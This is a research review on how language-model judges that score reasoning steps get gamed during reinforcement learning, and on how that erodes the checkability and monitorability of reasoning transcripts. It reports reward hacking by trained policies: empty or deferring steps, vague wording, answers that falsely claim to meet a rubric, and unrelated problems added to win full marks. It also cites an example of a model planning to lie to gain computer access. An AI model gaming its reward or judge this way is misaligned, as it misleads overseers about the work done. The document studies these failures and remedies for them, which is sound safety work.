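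Training only on the finished result raised the overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding the judge's scores at a fixed weight led to the repeated tool calls and unfinished tasks described earlier, and the policy did worse on three of the four task types than it did when trained only on the finished result. But on the longest tasks, the same fixed-weight scores raised the result from 0.201 to 0.239. Step scores may be most useful on long tasks where the policy has little other guidance.

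Summing cannot fully explain this failure. The method compared each turn only with the same turn in other attempts at the task, so extra turns did not simply accumulate reward. More likely, the judge scored one more inspection higher than a final submission at the same point. If so, replacing the sum would not have solved the problem, because the policy could still earn more reward by choosing the more cautious action each time.

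A written judgment can also work well as a reward. In the most successful version of *ScalePRM*'s training without direct step rewards, the judge critiqued every step, but only its final verdict determined the policy's reward. The resulting model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on known answers.

That success depended on the format rules. The policy received no reward unless its response contained exactly one final answer in a box, with no text after the answer section, so an announcement alone would score zero. Without these rules, the policy learned another trick. It attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, where the correct answer was 204, and then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2. The judge gave the response full marks, even though the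 added claims, which were specific and true, answered a different question.

Scoring only complete answers removes the direct reward for extra steps. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a judge's scores for whole programs, with checks that filtered out invalid code. Over 650 updates, both the judge's scores and the share of programs that passed their tests rose steadily. This is evidence that long training on a learned reward can avoid collapse, but the experiment didn't test whether step scores are safe.

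Judges that score whole answers can fail too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about the quality of each response. The trained model's accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse in that experiment.

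### How far the results reach

The policies trained directly on step scores had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A stronger policy can solve more problems, which makes committing to an answer more rewarding. It may also be better at finding text that the judge overrates. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Tiwari and colleagues' result is the most striking but also the easiest to discount, because their policy could rarely solve its training problems and earned nothing for correct answers. The first objection applies less to Cheng and colleagues' results, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed even though it could solve 71.8% of one set of 500 MATH problems before training.

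None of the experiments tested for avoidance in the setup developers would most want to know about, which combines a judge that scores only the absence of errors, the minimum rule, and a reward for correct answers on every problem. Cheng and colleagues came closest, but they had answers for only a tenth of the problems. The video-editing agent received an outcome reward on every task and still often failed to finish, but its judge scored turns for more than the absence of errors.

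The experiments also measured accuracy, length and the number of steps, but not how many checkable claims each solution contained. This makes the successful runs harder to interpret, because a policy could reach more correct answers while leaving more of its reasoning vague, and these measurements wouldn't show it.

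## How judges respond to hedged and vague answers

Besides writing an empty step, a policy can lower its risk by hedging a claim, as in "I think it has 24", or by wording it so broadly that it is hard to disprove. Whether either tactic raises the score depends on the judge, and most of the evidence comes from judges that score whole answers.

This evidence applies to steps only if judges react to the wording of one line of working much as they react to the wording of a complete answer. Some of these judges had a reference answer, while a stepwise judge usually has only the question and the earlier steps. With less to check against, it may rely more on wording. But a line of arithmetic is easier to check than a historical fact, and "perhaps" is normal in the middle of a solution, where the next step may test the conjecture. Hedging could therefore affect the judging of steps more or less than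 the judging of complete answers. No published study appears to have varied the hedging inside single steps while keeping the claim the same.

### Words of uncertainty lower the score

The most direct test is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). The team started with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then produced two more versions of each, one with a strengthener such as "I am confident that" and one with a weakener such as "I'm not sure, but". The team used the 20 most common phrases of each kind in language models' writing, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. The facts stayed the same, so a judge given the reference answer should have reached the same verdict on all three versions.

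The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted as correct. GPT-4 wrote the answers. Of these, 844 were right and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthener | Right, weakener | Wrong, plain | Wrong, weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
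| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

With weakeners added, Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers. Larger judges were mostly steadier, but GPT-4o dropped 19 points. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. The drops were smaller on the other 1,000 answers, which came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with GPT-4o falling from 88.9% to 82.3%.

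Strengtheners and weakeners barely changed the accuracy of human judges' verdicts, which was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners, although each figure rests on only 100 answers. In the models' defence, some weakeners are more than hedges. "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" comes close to declining to answer, and a strict judge might treat it that way, though the human judges mostly ignored such phrases and judged the answer itself.

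EMBER also asked judges to choose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction, and the stronger judges did better on this task. GPT-4o chose the right response 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. A penalty on hedging can still reverse a comparison between two models. When Llama-3-70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the team added weakeners to them.

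### Why hedging would not pay

These results count against the idea that judges reward hedging. The table also shows that, with four of the five judges, a policy would lose by hedging however unsure it was. Suppose a policy has an answer that is right with probability p, and GPT-4o is the judge. The chance of acceptance is

- plain: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p)
- hedged: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p)

The judges would accept the plain version more often than the hedged one at every value of p. At 50% confidence, GPT-4o would accept the plain version 55% of the time and the hedged version 43% of the time. A judge that scored only correctness would accept both equally often, and one that valued honesty would accept the hedged version more often when the answer was wrong. These judges rejected hedged answers more often than plain ones even when the answer was wrong.

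The penalty doesn't by itself push a policy towards empty steps, since the policy can avoid it by stating the claim plainly. The more direct risk is bluffing. But if other training has taught the policy to hedge whenever it is unsure, and the judge gives empty steps full marks, the penalty makes leaving the claim out more attractive. EMBER had no empty answers, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

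Developers sometimes instruct judges to penalize hedging. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a prompt for checking solutions against a standard answer, which requires the solutions to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning". Its list of unacceptable phrases includes "let us assume", which, taken literally, would rule out proofs by contradiction that use it.

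### Newer judges

Most later studies found the same bias, but it is much weaker in the best judges. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher.

Reward models that output only a number resemble most process reward models more closely than prompted judges do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them by opening answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Hedging the correct answer this way lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. When both versions were wrong, all five preferred the one without the hedge.

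They also tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers. A good reward model would prefer high confidence mainly on questions where it can identify the right answer. The rank correlation between the confidence a model preferred and its own correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect, so a policy would gain little from learning to state its confidence accurately. The team partly fixed this by subtracting a single direction, associated with hedging, from each model's internal activity. The models then preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong and plain answers on questions they got right.

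Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, made the test harder by weakening the wording of the better answer in each pair and also making the worse one more assertive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reversed 5.9% of its originally correct verdicts, o4-mini reversed 10.3%, and Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, reversed 68.4%. Two recent reward models flipped on 6% to 7% of pairs and several others on about 20%.

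The most recent results are better still. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired hedged correct answers with assertive wrong ones on 500 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The paper has no results for the same pairs without the wording changes, so some of the errors may not be due to hedging. Adding a warning about assertive wording to the prompt raised the two weaker judges' accuracy to about 96%.

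A strong prompted judge may now penalize hedging only slightly, at least on short factual questions. Training could still amplify a slight preference against hedging.

### When vague answers win

Vague answers are harder for a judge to notice than hedged ones, because they may contain no words of uncertainty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness as one of five features that judges might overvalue, alongside length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user.

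The experiment used 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing, where a good answer should be specific. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to sound comprehensive while giving little detail on any point. Comparing the vague version with the original would have been unfair, because any rewriting might change the style. So GPT-4o rewrote the vague version to be concrete and about the same length, and the judges compared the two rewritten versions.

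Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two figures from N such pairs:

- skew = (pairs where the judge prefers the vague answer) / N
- miscalibration = (pairs where the judge's preference differs from the human majority's) / N

For example, if a judge prefers the vague answer in three of five pairs and people prefer the specific one in all five, skew and miscalibration are both 60%. Miscalibration should be zero, but some skew is acceptable because people sometimes prefer the vague answer too.

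The four reward models preferred the vague answer in about 61% of pairs on average. Their miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with the human majority, was above 50%, so they were no better than chance on this feature. Three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they differed most from human preferences on vagueness and length.

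Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from vague statements being "less falsifiable, and thus less penalized in training data". This is the mechanism behind avoidance, but here it acts on the people or models that labelled the judge's training data, who find fewer mistakes in a vague answer. The idea is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Retraining the reward models on pairs like these reduced the bias. This shows that the models can learn to penalize vagueness, but it doesn't explain why they had favoured it.

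For the other four features, the team recruited people online to compare the answers. Three of the authors compared the vagueness answers themselves because those questions needed specialist knowledge. They agreed with each other more than the online participants did on any other feature, but their judgments also warrant caution because they knew what the study was about and could probably tell which answer was meant to be vague.

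The rewriting made the answers broader as well as vaguer, because GPT-4o was prompted to touch on "a wider range of related aspects". In the published example, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions. The vague answer covers objectives, data, methods, evaluation, applications and challenges under separate labels, while the specific one names model families such as BERT and explains what they contribute. A judge might have preferred the vague answer for its coverage or layout. The result may therefore not apply to a single vague step, such as "The prime factors determine the count", which has neither advantage.

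### Hedges lose, but broad wording can win

The two sets of findings are compatible. A judge can penalise "I think it has 24 divisors" for the doubt, and also for the number if it is wrong. "The count follows from the structure of the prime factorisation" contains no hedge and no number, so the judge can't penalise it on either ground. Training against such a judge would therefore reward a policy for dropping "I think" and then, on problems where it often gets the number wrong, for dropping the number as well.

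*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* reports that policies trained on step scores turned to "conservative analyses and concise responses" that sidestepped the judge. They often analysed the given conditions thoroughly, then drew the wrong conclusion and answered incorrectly. Restating and analysing the conditions carries little risk, so this behaviour fits the pattern of postponing checkable claims, though the paper describes it through a set of cases and does not measure it.

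However, false detail also misleads some judges, so they don't simply prefer claims that are hard to refute. Zhou and colleagues added specific-looking numbers and terminology to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. This flipped 75.1% of correct verdicts from Auto-J-13B, another model fine-tuned for judging, but only 1.7% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly only 78.8% of the time, though assertive wording had had almost no effect on it. Gemma 4 26B's accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. An invented citation is a checkable claim, but these judges had no evident way to look it up.

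A simpler explanation for all of these results is that judges overvalue text that sounds knowledgeable. Hedging makes an answer sound less knowledgeable, while broad surveys and invented citations make it sound more knowledgeable. If this is right, whether a policy learns to be vague or to give false details depends on what its judge can check. When the judge catches false numbers, broad wording is a safer way to sound informed than detail. Vagueness is therefore the more likely problem in mathematics, where a capable judge can verify most steps.

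### Answers that say they meet the criteria

A policy can also describe the work instead of doing it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained policies to answer science questions with a rubric, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read the whole response and returned true or false for each item. The score was

(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all positive items).

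Some policies first learned to imitate answers from a stronger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score, and then trained on the judge's scores. After 600 updates, one of these policies was asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula for how likely a physical system is to be in each of its states, under an added constraint. Its response stated that the derivation "is first presented", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response 1.000, although it contained no derivation. A policy from a different training run wrote out formulas for the same task and got 0.648.

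To measure the problem, the team searched for such phrases and had the same judge grade the flagged responses again, this time with instructions not to give credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote the text that supported each item. In a second run, the teacher was not told to maximise the score, and the policy learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications" and "Provide a final answer", and scored 30 out of 30.

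| Training run | Responses flagged | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then rubric scores | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Imitation with the revised teacher prompt, then rubric scores | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |
| Word-by-word guidance from the teacher, then rubric scores | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The search for outlines flagged any response with five or more bullet points beginning with instructions such as "Discuss", so the 42.6% may include some legitimate advice. The regraded scores are better evidence because they depend on whether the response contained the content.

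The outlines consist of deferring steps, written as commands that nobody carried out. The false claims of compliance are different because a reader could quickly refute them by looking for the derivation. The judge mistakenly treated a statement about the answer as evidence for it. The original prompt asked only for true or false, so the judge didn't have to point to the content.

The last row shows that a weak judge doesn't always lead to this outcome. That run used the same judge and rubrics, but its policy had learned from the teacher's word-by-word guidance on its own responses instead of imitating complete answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitated answers may already have contained some claims of compliance, which the judge's scores then reinforced. Once the habit was common, all eight responses to the same question received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could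 no longer separate good responses from empty ones in those groups.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models judging solutions against a reference answer can accept a generic reasoning opener, or even a lone symbol, as correct. This resembles the perfect score that the announcement received in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, although their judge scored steps and had no reference answer.

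### Missing steps

The closest evidence on steps comes from a study of omitted steps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps in each solution and asked three prompted judges to rate the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. At the median length of 13 steps, the heaviest deletion removes six.

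Even then, the average rating stayed around 3. The judges (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini) seemed to treat text that read smoothly as complete. They were much better at detecting a bad step than a missing one. When Mittal and Arike replaced one step with an illogical version and pointed the judges to it, the judges caught it 82.7% to 94.7% of the time, though they also rejected 10% to 30% of sound steps.

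The standard for completeness is less certain than the standard for errors, because GPT-4.1 set it with access to the deleted steps, and a capable reader can fill some gaps without help. Still, a model that avoids checkable claims would benefit from the difference.

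## What postponed claims do to a transcript's falsifiability

When a judge overlooks missing steps, the problem passes to whoever reads the transcript later, because a reader can't refute a claim that isn't there. A transcript is falsifiable, in roughly Popper's sense, to the extent that a reader could find statements in it to be false. The argument that stepwise judges threaten this has three premises and a conclusion:

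1. Training on step scores can shift a model towards empty steps.
2. Empty steps give a reader fewer statements to refute.
3. Checking reasoning depends on intermediate statements that a reader could refute.
4. So transcripts can score better while becoming harder to fault.

The training experiments described earlier support the first premise, at least for policies of up to 9 billion parameters. Rewards for whole answers can have a similar effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward that a 2-billion-parameter model got for answering "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions. The model almost never gave that answer when the reward was −0.5 and always gave it when the reward was 0.3.

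The second premise holds when empty steps replace claims, as in avoidance. Padding leaves the claims in place, but a reader has to find them among the filler.

Postponing checkable claims can make a transcript harder to fault. But the experiments on step scores did not count checkable claims, so they don't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

### How fewer claims hide a flaw

Suppose a solution rests on a mistaken idea that affects every checkable claim in it, and a reader has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake in each claim. If these chances are independent, the reader catches the flaw at least once with probability

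1 − 0.7^n,

where n is the number of claims.

| Checkable claims | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |

A 30% chance of catching an error is realistic for human experts reading scientific papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which 607 reviewers for a medical journal read papers with nine major errors added. On average they found 2.6, or 29%.

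The assumption of independence is weaker. *Keep calm and carry on*, which describes the same kind of test, reports an average of 2.58 errors found, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same independent chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4, so some reviewers probably found many errors while others found hardly any. If readers of transcripts vary as much, a beta-binomial model, which gives each reader a different detection rate, predicts that eight claims would expose the flaw about 85% of the time and two claims about 48%.

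Claims can also depend on each other. *FoE* (2026) describes how a wrong value, once written, gets reused in later steps and causes further errors. A reader who accepts the value the first time will probably accept it again. In the worst case, when eight claims are built on one wrong number, the reader has only one real chance to object, and the probability of catching the flaw falls back to 30%.

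The calculation may also understate the problem, because a policy that learns to avoid being marked wrong will tend to drop the claims most likely to expose the flaw. Suppose two of the eight claims each have a 60% chance of exposing it and the other six each have a 20% chance, so the average is still 30%. All eight together expose the flaw 96% of the time. If the policy keeps only two of the safer claims, the chance drops to 36%, well below the 51% in the table.

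A reader with limited attention, however, may check each claim less carefully when there are more of them. But the chance per claim would have to fall from 30% to about 8.5% before eight claims were no better than two. Filler could contribute to that fall without adding anything to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, many of whom complained that transcripts were too long and repetitive to follow.

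More claims make real errors in a transcript easier to find, but they also bring more false alarms. If a reader wrongly objects to 5% of sound claims, a flawless solution with eight claims draws at least one objection 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a solution with two. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) notes the same effect in language models that check one step at a time.

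### Measuring falsifiability

Consider two correct answers to the question of how many divisors 360 has. A perfect no-error judge would give every step in both full marks.

| Step | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5" | "Let us work through this step by step" |
| 2 | "Adding one to each exponent gives 4, 3 and 2" | "We need the number of divisors of 360" |
| 3 | "4 × 3 × 2 = 24" | "Next we use the prime factors" |
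| 4 | "So 360 has 24 divisors" | "So 360 has 24 divisors" |

Simple counts separate them clearly:

| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per step | 1 | 0.25 |
| Position of the first checkable claim | Step 1 | Step 4 |
| Share of steps that a reader could refute alone | 75% | 25% |

Here "alone" means with only the question and the step itself. The second step of answer A fails this test because the reader needs the exponents from the first step.

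Chen and colleagues used something close to the first measure. They split 13 long reasoning transcripts into 2,030 sentences and found that 1,171 (58%) contained an objectively checkable claim. Sentences such as "Let us consider this approach" and "This seems reasonable" did not count. Their definition doesn't exclude repeats, so the share of sentences that added a new claim was probably lower.

The position of the first claim matters more to someone supervising a model while it works than to someone reading the finished transcript, because the supervisor can't object to anything until that claim appears.

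The share of steps that a reader could refute in isolation affects how hard each check is. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that language models detected errors better when they checked each step against only the earlier statements it relied on. *VeryTrace* (2026) distinguishes calculations, which a program can redo and compare, from assumptions and deductions, which a language model has to judge for soundness. A stricter version of the measure would count only the steps that a program could refute.

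A policy could improve all of these numbers by adding trivial claims. *LogicTrack* (2026) requires every reasoning step to present a new conclusion, which rules out a step that only postpones a claim, but not one that states "360 is even". In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that, in factual text, models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements scored over 80% for accuracy while conveying no substantial knowledge.

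Their remedy is to drop any claim that another selected claim already implies, and to weight the rest by how surprising they are:

weight = −log P(claim, given what is obvious about the topic).

A claim that is 99% likely given the obvious facts gets a weight of 0.01, while one that is 5% likely gets 3.0. In a transcript, the obvious facts would be the question and the earlier steps. Weighting claims this way would be harder in mathematics, because a correct conclusion follows with certainty from those facts. The probability would have to describe what a typical reader expects.

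### Why accuracy per claim is not enough

It might seem simpler to measure the share of claims that are correct. Researchers who study long factual answers, such as biographies, have mostly done this, as *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out. If an answer makes T claims and evidence supports S of them, the usual measures are

- precision = S / T
- recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
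- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With K = 20, an answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.10. An answer with 24 true claims out of 30 has a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 if every claim in a long answer had support and 0 otherwise. The last column is their accuracy figure multiplied by their number of claims.

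| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, after training | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Various topics, before training | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| Various topics, after training | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |

The model cut many false claims from its biographies, but it also lost nearly half of the true ones. On various topics, where about 90% of its claims were already correct, true claims accounted for about 83% of the drop in claims. A second version, which learned from scores on a summary of its reasoning, did better on biographies. About 6.1 of its 8.0 claims per answer were correct, so making fewer claims doesn't always mean making fewer correct ones.

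These losses occurred even though the reward included a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with little information. If each claim is right 95% of the time, a one-claim answer with the full penalty still scores higher on average (0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75) than a ten-claim answer with no penalty (0.60, the chance that all ten claims are right).

Training for precision can also lead a model to add claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each question. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they instead used reinforcement learning with only a precision reward, correct claims rose to 30.0. The model added true statements that were less relevant to the question, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only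 43.5% of the time.

The formula helps explain the difference. The reward was S / (T + 1) instead of S / T, to avoid dividing by zero. One correct claim therefore scored 0.5 and ten scored 0.91, which rewarded the model for writing more.

How a test treats answers without claims can reverse a ranking of models. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five training methods on the same base model. The model with the highest precision on biographies, 0.374 compared with 0.351 before training, made 0.6 claims per answer and had a recall of 0.019. On general factual questions, its precision was 0.101 if answers without claims scored zero and 0.781 if the test left them out, compared with 0.618 for the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the rate of declined questions alongside accuracy.

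Precision can also stay the same when an answer loses its most important information. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove key information from answers to open-ended questions. The average number of claims fell from 29.0 to 20.0, but precision stayed at 83.6%. One question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the shortened answer discusses his life without naming the Apache.

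Measuring recall against a reference list of facts can catch such gaps. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts this list from sources and can weight each fact by importance. It also shows why counting claims is not enough. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini covered almost as many, 42.6%, with 5.2 claims per fact and higher precision. A reference list for a mathematical proof would have to allow for different valid routes.

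A transcript may keep all its claims but make them less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in more general terms and reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and specificity. The method generalizes claims to express uncertainty honestly, but a policy trained on accuracy could learn to do the same to increase its reward.

### If a reader can check the final answer

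The most practical objection is that intermediate claims hardly matter if the final answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues provide some support for this. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to difficult physics questions and had eight language models look for errors. The best of the eight scored 0.844 for balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and sound solutions. Flagging every solution whose answer differed from the answer key would have scored 0.888.

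But this method misses every flawed argument that ends in the right answer. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a reasoning error. Giving the checkers the correct answer raised their detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence it helped on those 24. Most of these errors were minor, and only two seriously undermined the argument for the answer. The objection is therefore strong for someone who only needs the answer to an exam question.

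It is much weaker when there is no reliable answer key, as with a new proof or a recommendation whose effects will take years to appear. Even on the physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues judged the published answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 cases they reviewed closely. A wrong key can also make a checker miss errors it would otherwise find. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a solution's own wrong answer as correct, the checkers flagged errors 39 percentage points less often than when they had no answer.

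### Whether an empty transcript gives itself away

A transcript that contains only "Thank you" explains nothing, so a reader could treat the lack of claims as a warning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a coverage score from 0 to 4 for how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the transcript. Pure filler scores 0. While developing the prompt for their automatic rater, they tested it on solutions with more and more of the derivation removed, ending with one that only announced an intention to solve the problem. The final prompt gave the scores they expected.

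Five leading models from late 2025 averaged 95% to 99% of the maximum score on difficult problems, which suggests that transcripts were far from empty at that time. However, Emmons and colleagues scored only transcripts that led to correct answers, and they warn that the scores may overestimate how well monitoring works in other settings.

This is a good reply to the extreme cases, but partial omissions are harder to see. In the detection example, going from eight claims to four lowers the chance of catching the flaw from 94% to 76%, and four claims in a fluent solution would not look suspicious. The judges in Mittal and Arike's study still rated solutions that had lost many of their middle steps as fairly complete. Even expert standards can allow gaps. Yeadon and colleagues' rules, for example, did not count an omitted proof as an error in itself.

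Readers may also check the wrong thing. One user Chen and colleagues surveyed first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable. A transcript made of sensible plans would pass that first check.

### Whether early claims lock in mistakes

Encouraging models to commit sooner could make their answers worse. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), final answers were substantially less accurate when a small change made the first reasoning step wrong. Postponing a claim might give a model time to avoid such a mistake.

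A model can commit to an intermediate result without committing to a final answer. For example, a model counting the divisors of 360 can write "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5", which the reader can check, before it settles on a count. Extra exploration doesn't reliably help. *FoE* found that the first solution a reasoning model wrote tended to be better than its later alternatives, because errors accumulated as the model continued.

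Hedging an early claim may not stop the model from relying on it later. In one transcript that Chen and colleagues examined, about a baseball player's 1977 season, the model introduced a statistic with "but I'm not sure", then treated it as fact in later steps without new evidence. The statistic would have been easier to challenge if the model had stated it plainly.

The objection still counts against making models state their first claim as early as possible. None of these studies compared early and late commitment while holding the model's total reasoning constant, so they can't show whether, or by how much, earlier claims would reduce accuracy. Grading early attempts harshly could also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues found that checking every claim in the reasoning had this effect on one test, and they suspect the checker treated tentative or later corrected statements as final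 mistakes.

### When written reasoning differs from the computation

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, a concern researchers call faithfulness. If it doesn't, refuting a written step shows a fault in the text but not necessarily in the model's computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into models' reasoning and observing what happened next.

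| Position of the error | Bypassed | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Middle | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| Late | 53.9% | 23.6% | 22.5% |

Models carried the error forward in a third of cases at most, so they often didn't depend on the exact text. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, models carried forward 38.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks but 4.8% on grade-school mathematics.

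*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) replies that validity is separate from faithfulness. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author thought of it, and someone who wants to use the proof needs to check the steps on the page. This fully answers the objection for readers who want to know whether an argument works.

Readers who want to know why a model gave its answer are harder to reassure, because a transcript could contain many checkable claims, all of them true, and still leave out the real reason. The results on harder tasks help somewhat, since the written steps seem to influence the answer more when the model needs them.

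### Readers who look for intent

Some people read transcripts to find out whether a model is planning something harmful. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a model writes that it will lie to a user to gain full access to their computer. That may be the most important sentence in the transcript for these readers, but because it states an intention, it is a deferring step and would lower the number of checkable claims per step.

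The third premise is wrong for this reader, who needs revealing statements more than refutable ones. No measure of falsifiability can replace a search for revealing statements, and a developer who removed every deferring step to make transcripts easier to check could also remove the warning. Both kinds of reader benefit from specific wording. "Next we sort out the permissions" doesn't help either of them much, because it contains no result to check and doesn't reveal how the model intends to get access.

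## Training changes that make claims worth stating

A policy trained on step scores can raise its reward without making claims, either by padding its solutions with empty steps or by avoiding claims that might be wrong. A change that stops padding may not stop avoidance, so it helps to check whether extra empty steps still earn reward under each remedy, and whether a claim made with fairly high confidence earns at least as much as an empty step.

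### Capping what step scores can add

After their policy learned to fill its solutions with one-word steps, Gao and colleagues tried two ways to limit the total reward. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and turns any positive result into zero:

reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. No step can earn more than 0, so padding can't increase the total. Filler that the judge rates poorly, such as the step "ready", which scored 0.12, now lowers it.

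Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

- r_k − r_(k+1) for each step before step K − 1
- r_(K−1) for step K − 1
- 0 for the last step, because the outcome reward already covers it.

If we add up the rewards from step k onwards, the later scores cancel. With the weights in the experiment, 1 for step scores and 5 for a correct answer, the total is

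r_k + 5 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0).

The table shows how the two rules affected Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH. Plain summed scores had cut the first figure to 11.16%.

| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

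Both rules prevented the collapse, but the step scores then improved results only slightly. Across the six models Gao and colleagues trained, using Clip and Delta together beat the outcome reward alone by an average of 0.4 percentage points on the most likely answer and 1.2 points on sampled answers. One model's most likely answers got slightly worse.

Neither rule removes the reward for avoiding claims. Suppose the judge gives 0.98 to an empty step, 0.95 to a correct claim and 0.20 to a wrong one. A claim that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 on average. The last column shows how much stating the claim must raise the chance of a correct final answer for its expected reward to match that of an empty step.

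| Rule | Reward for ten extra empty steps | Success the claim must add |
|---|---|---|
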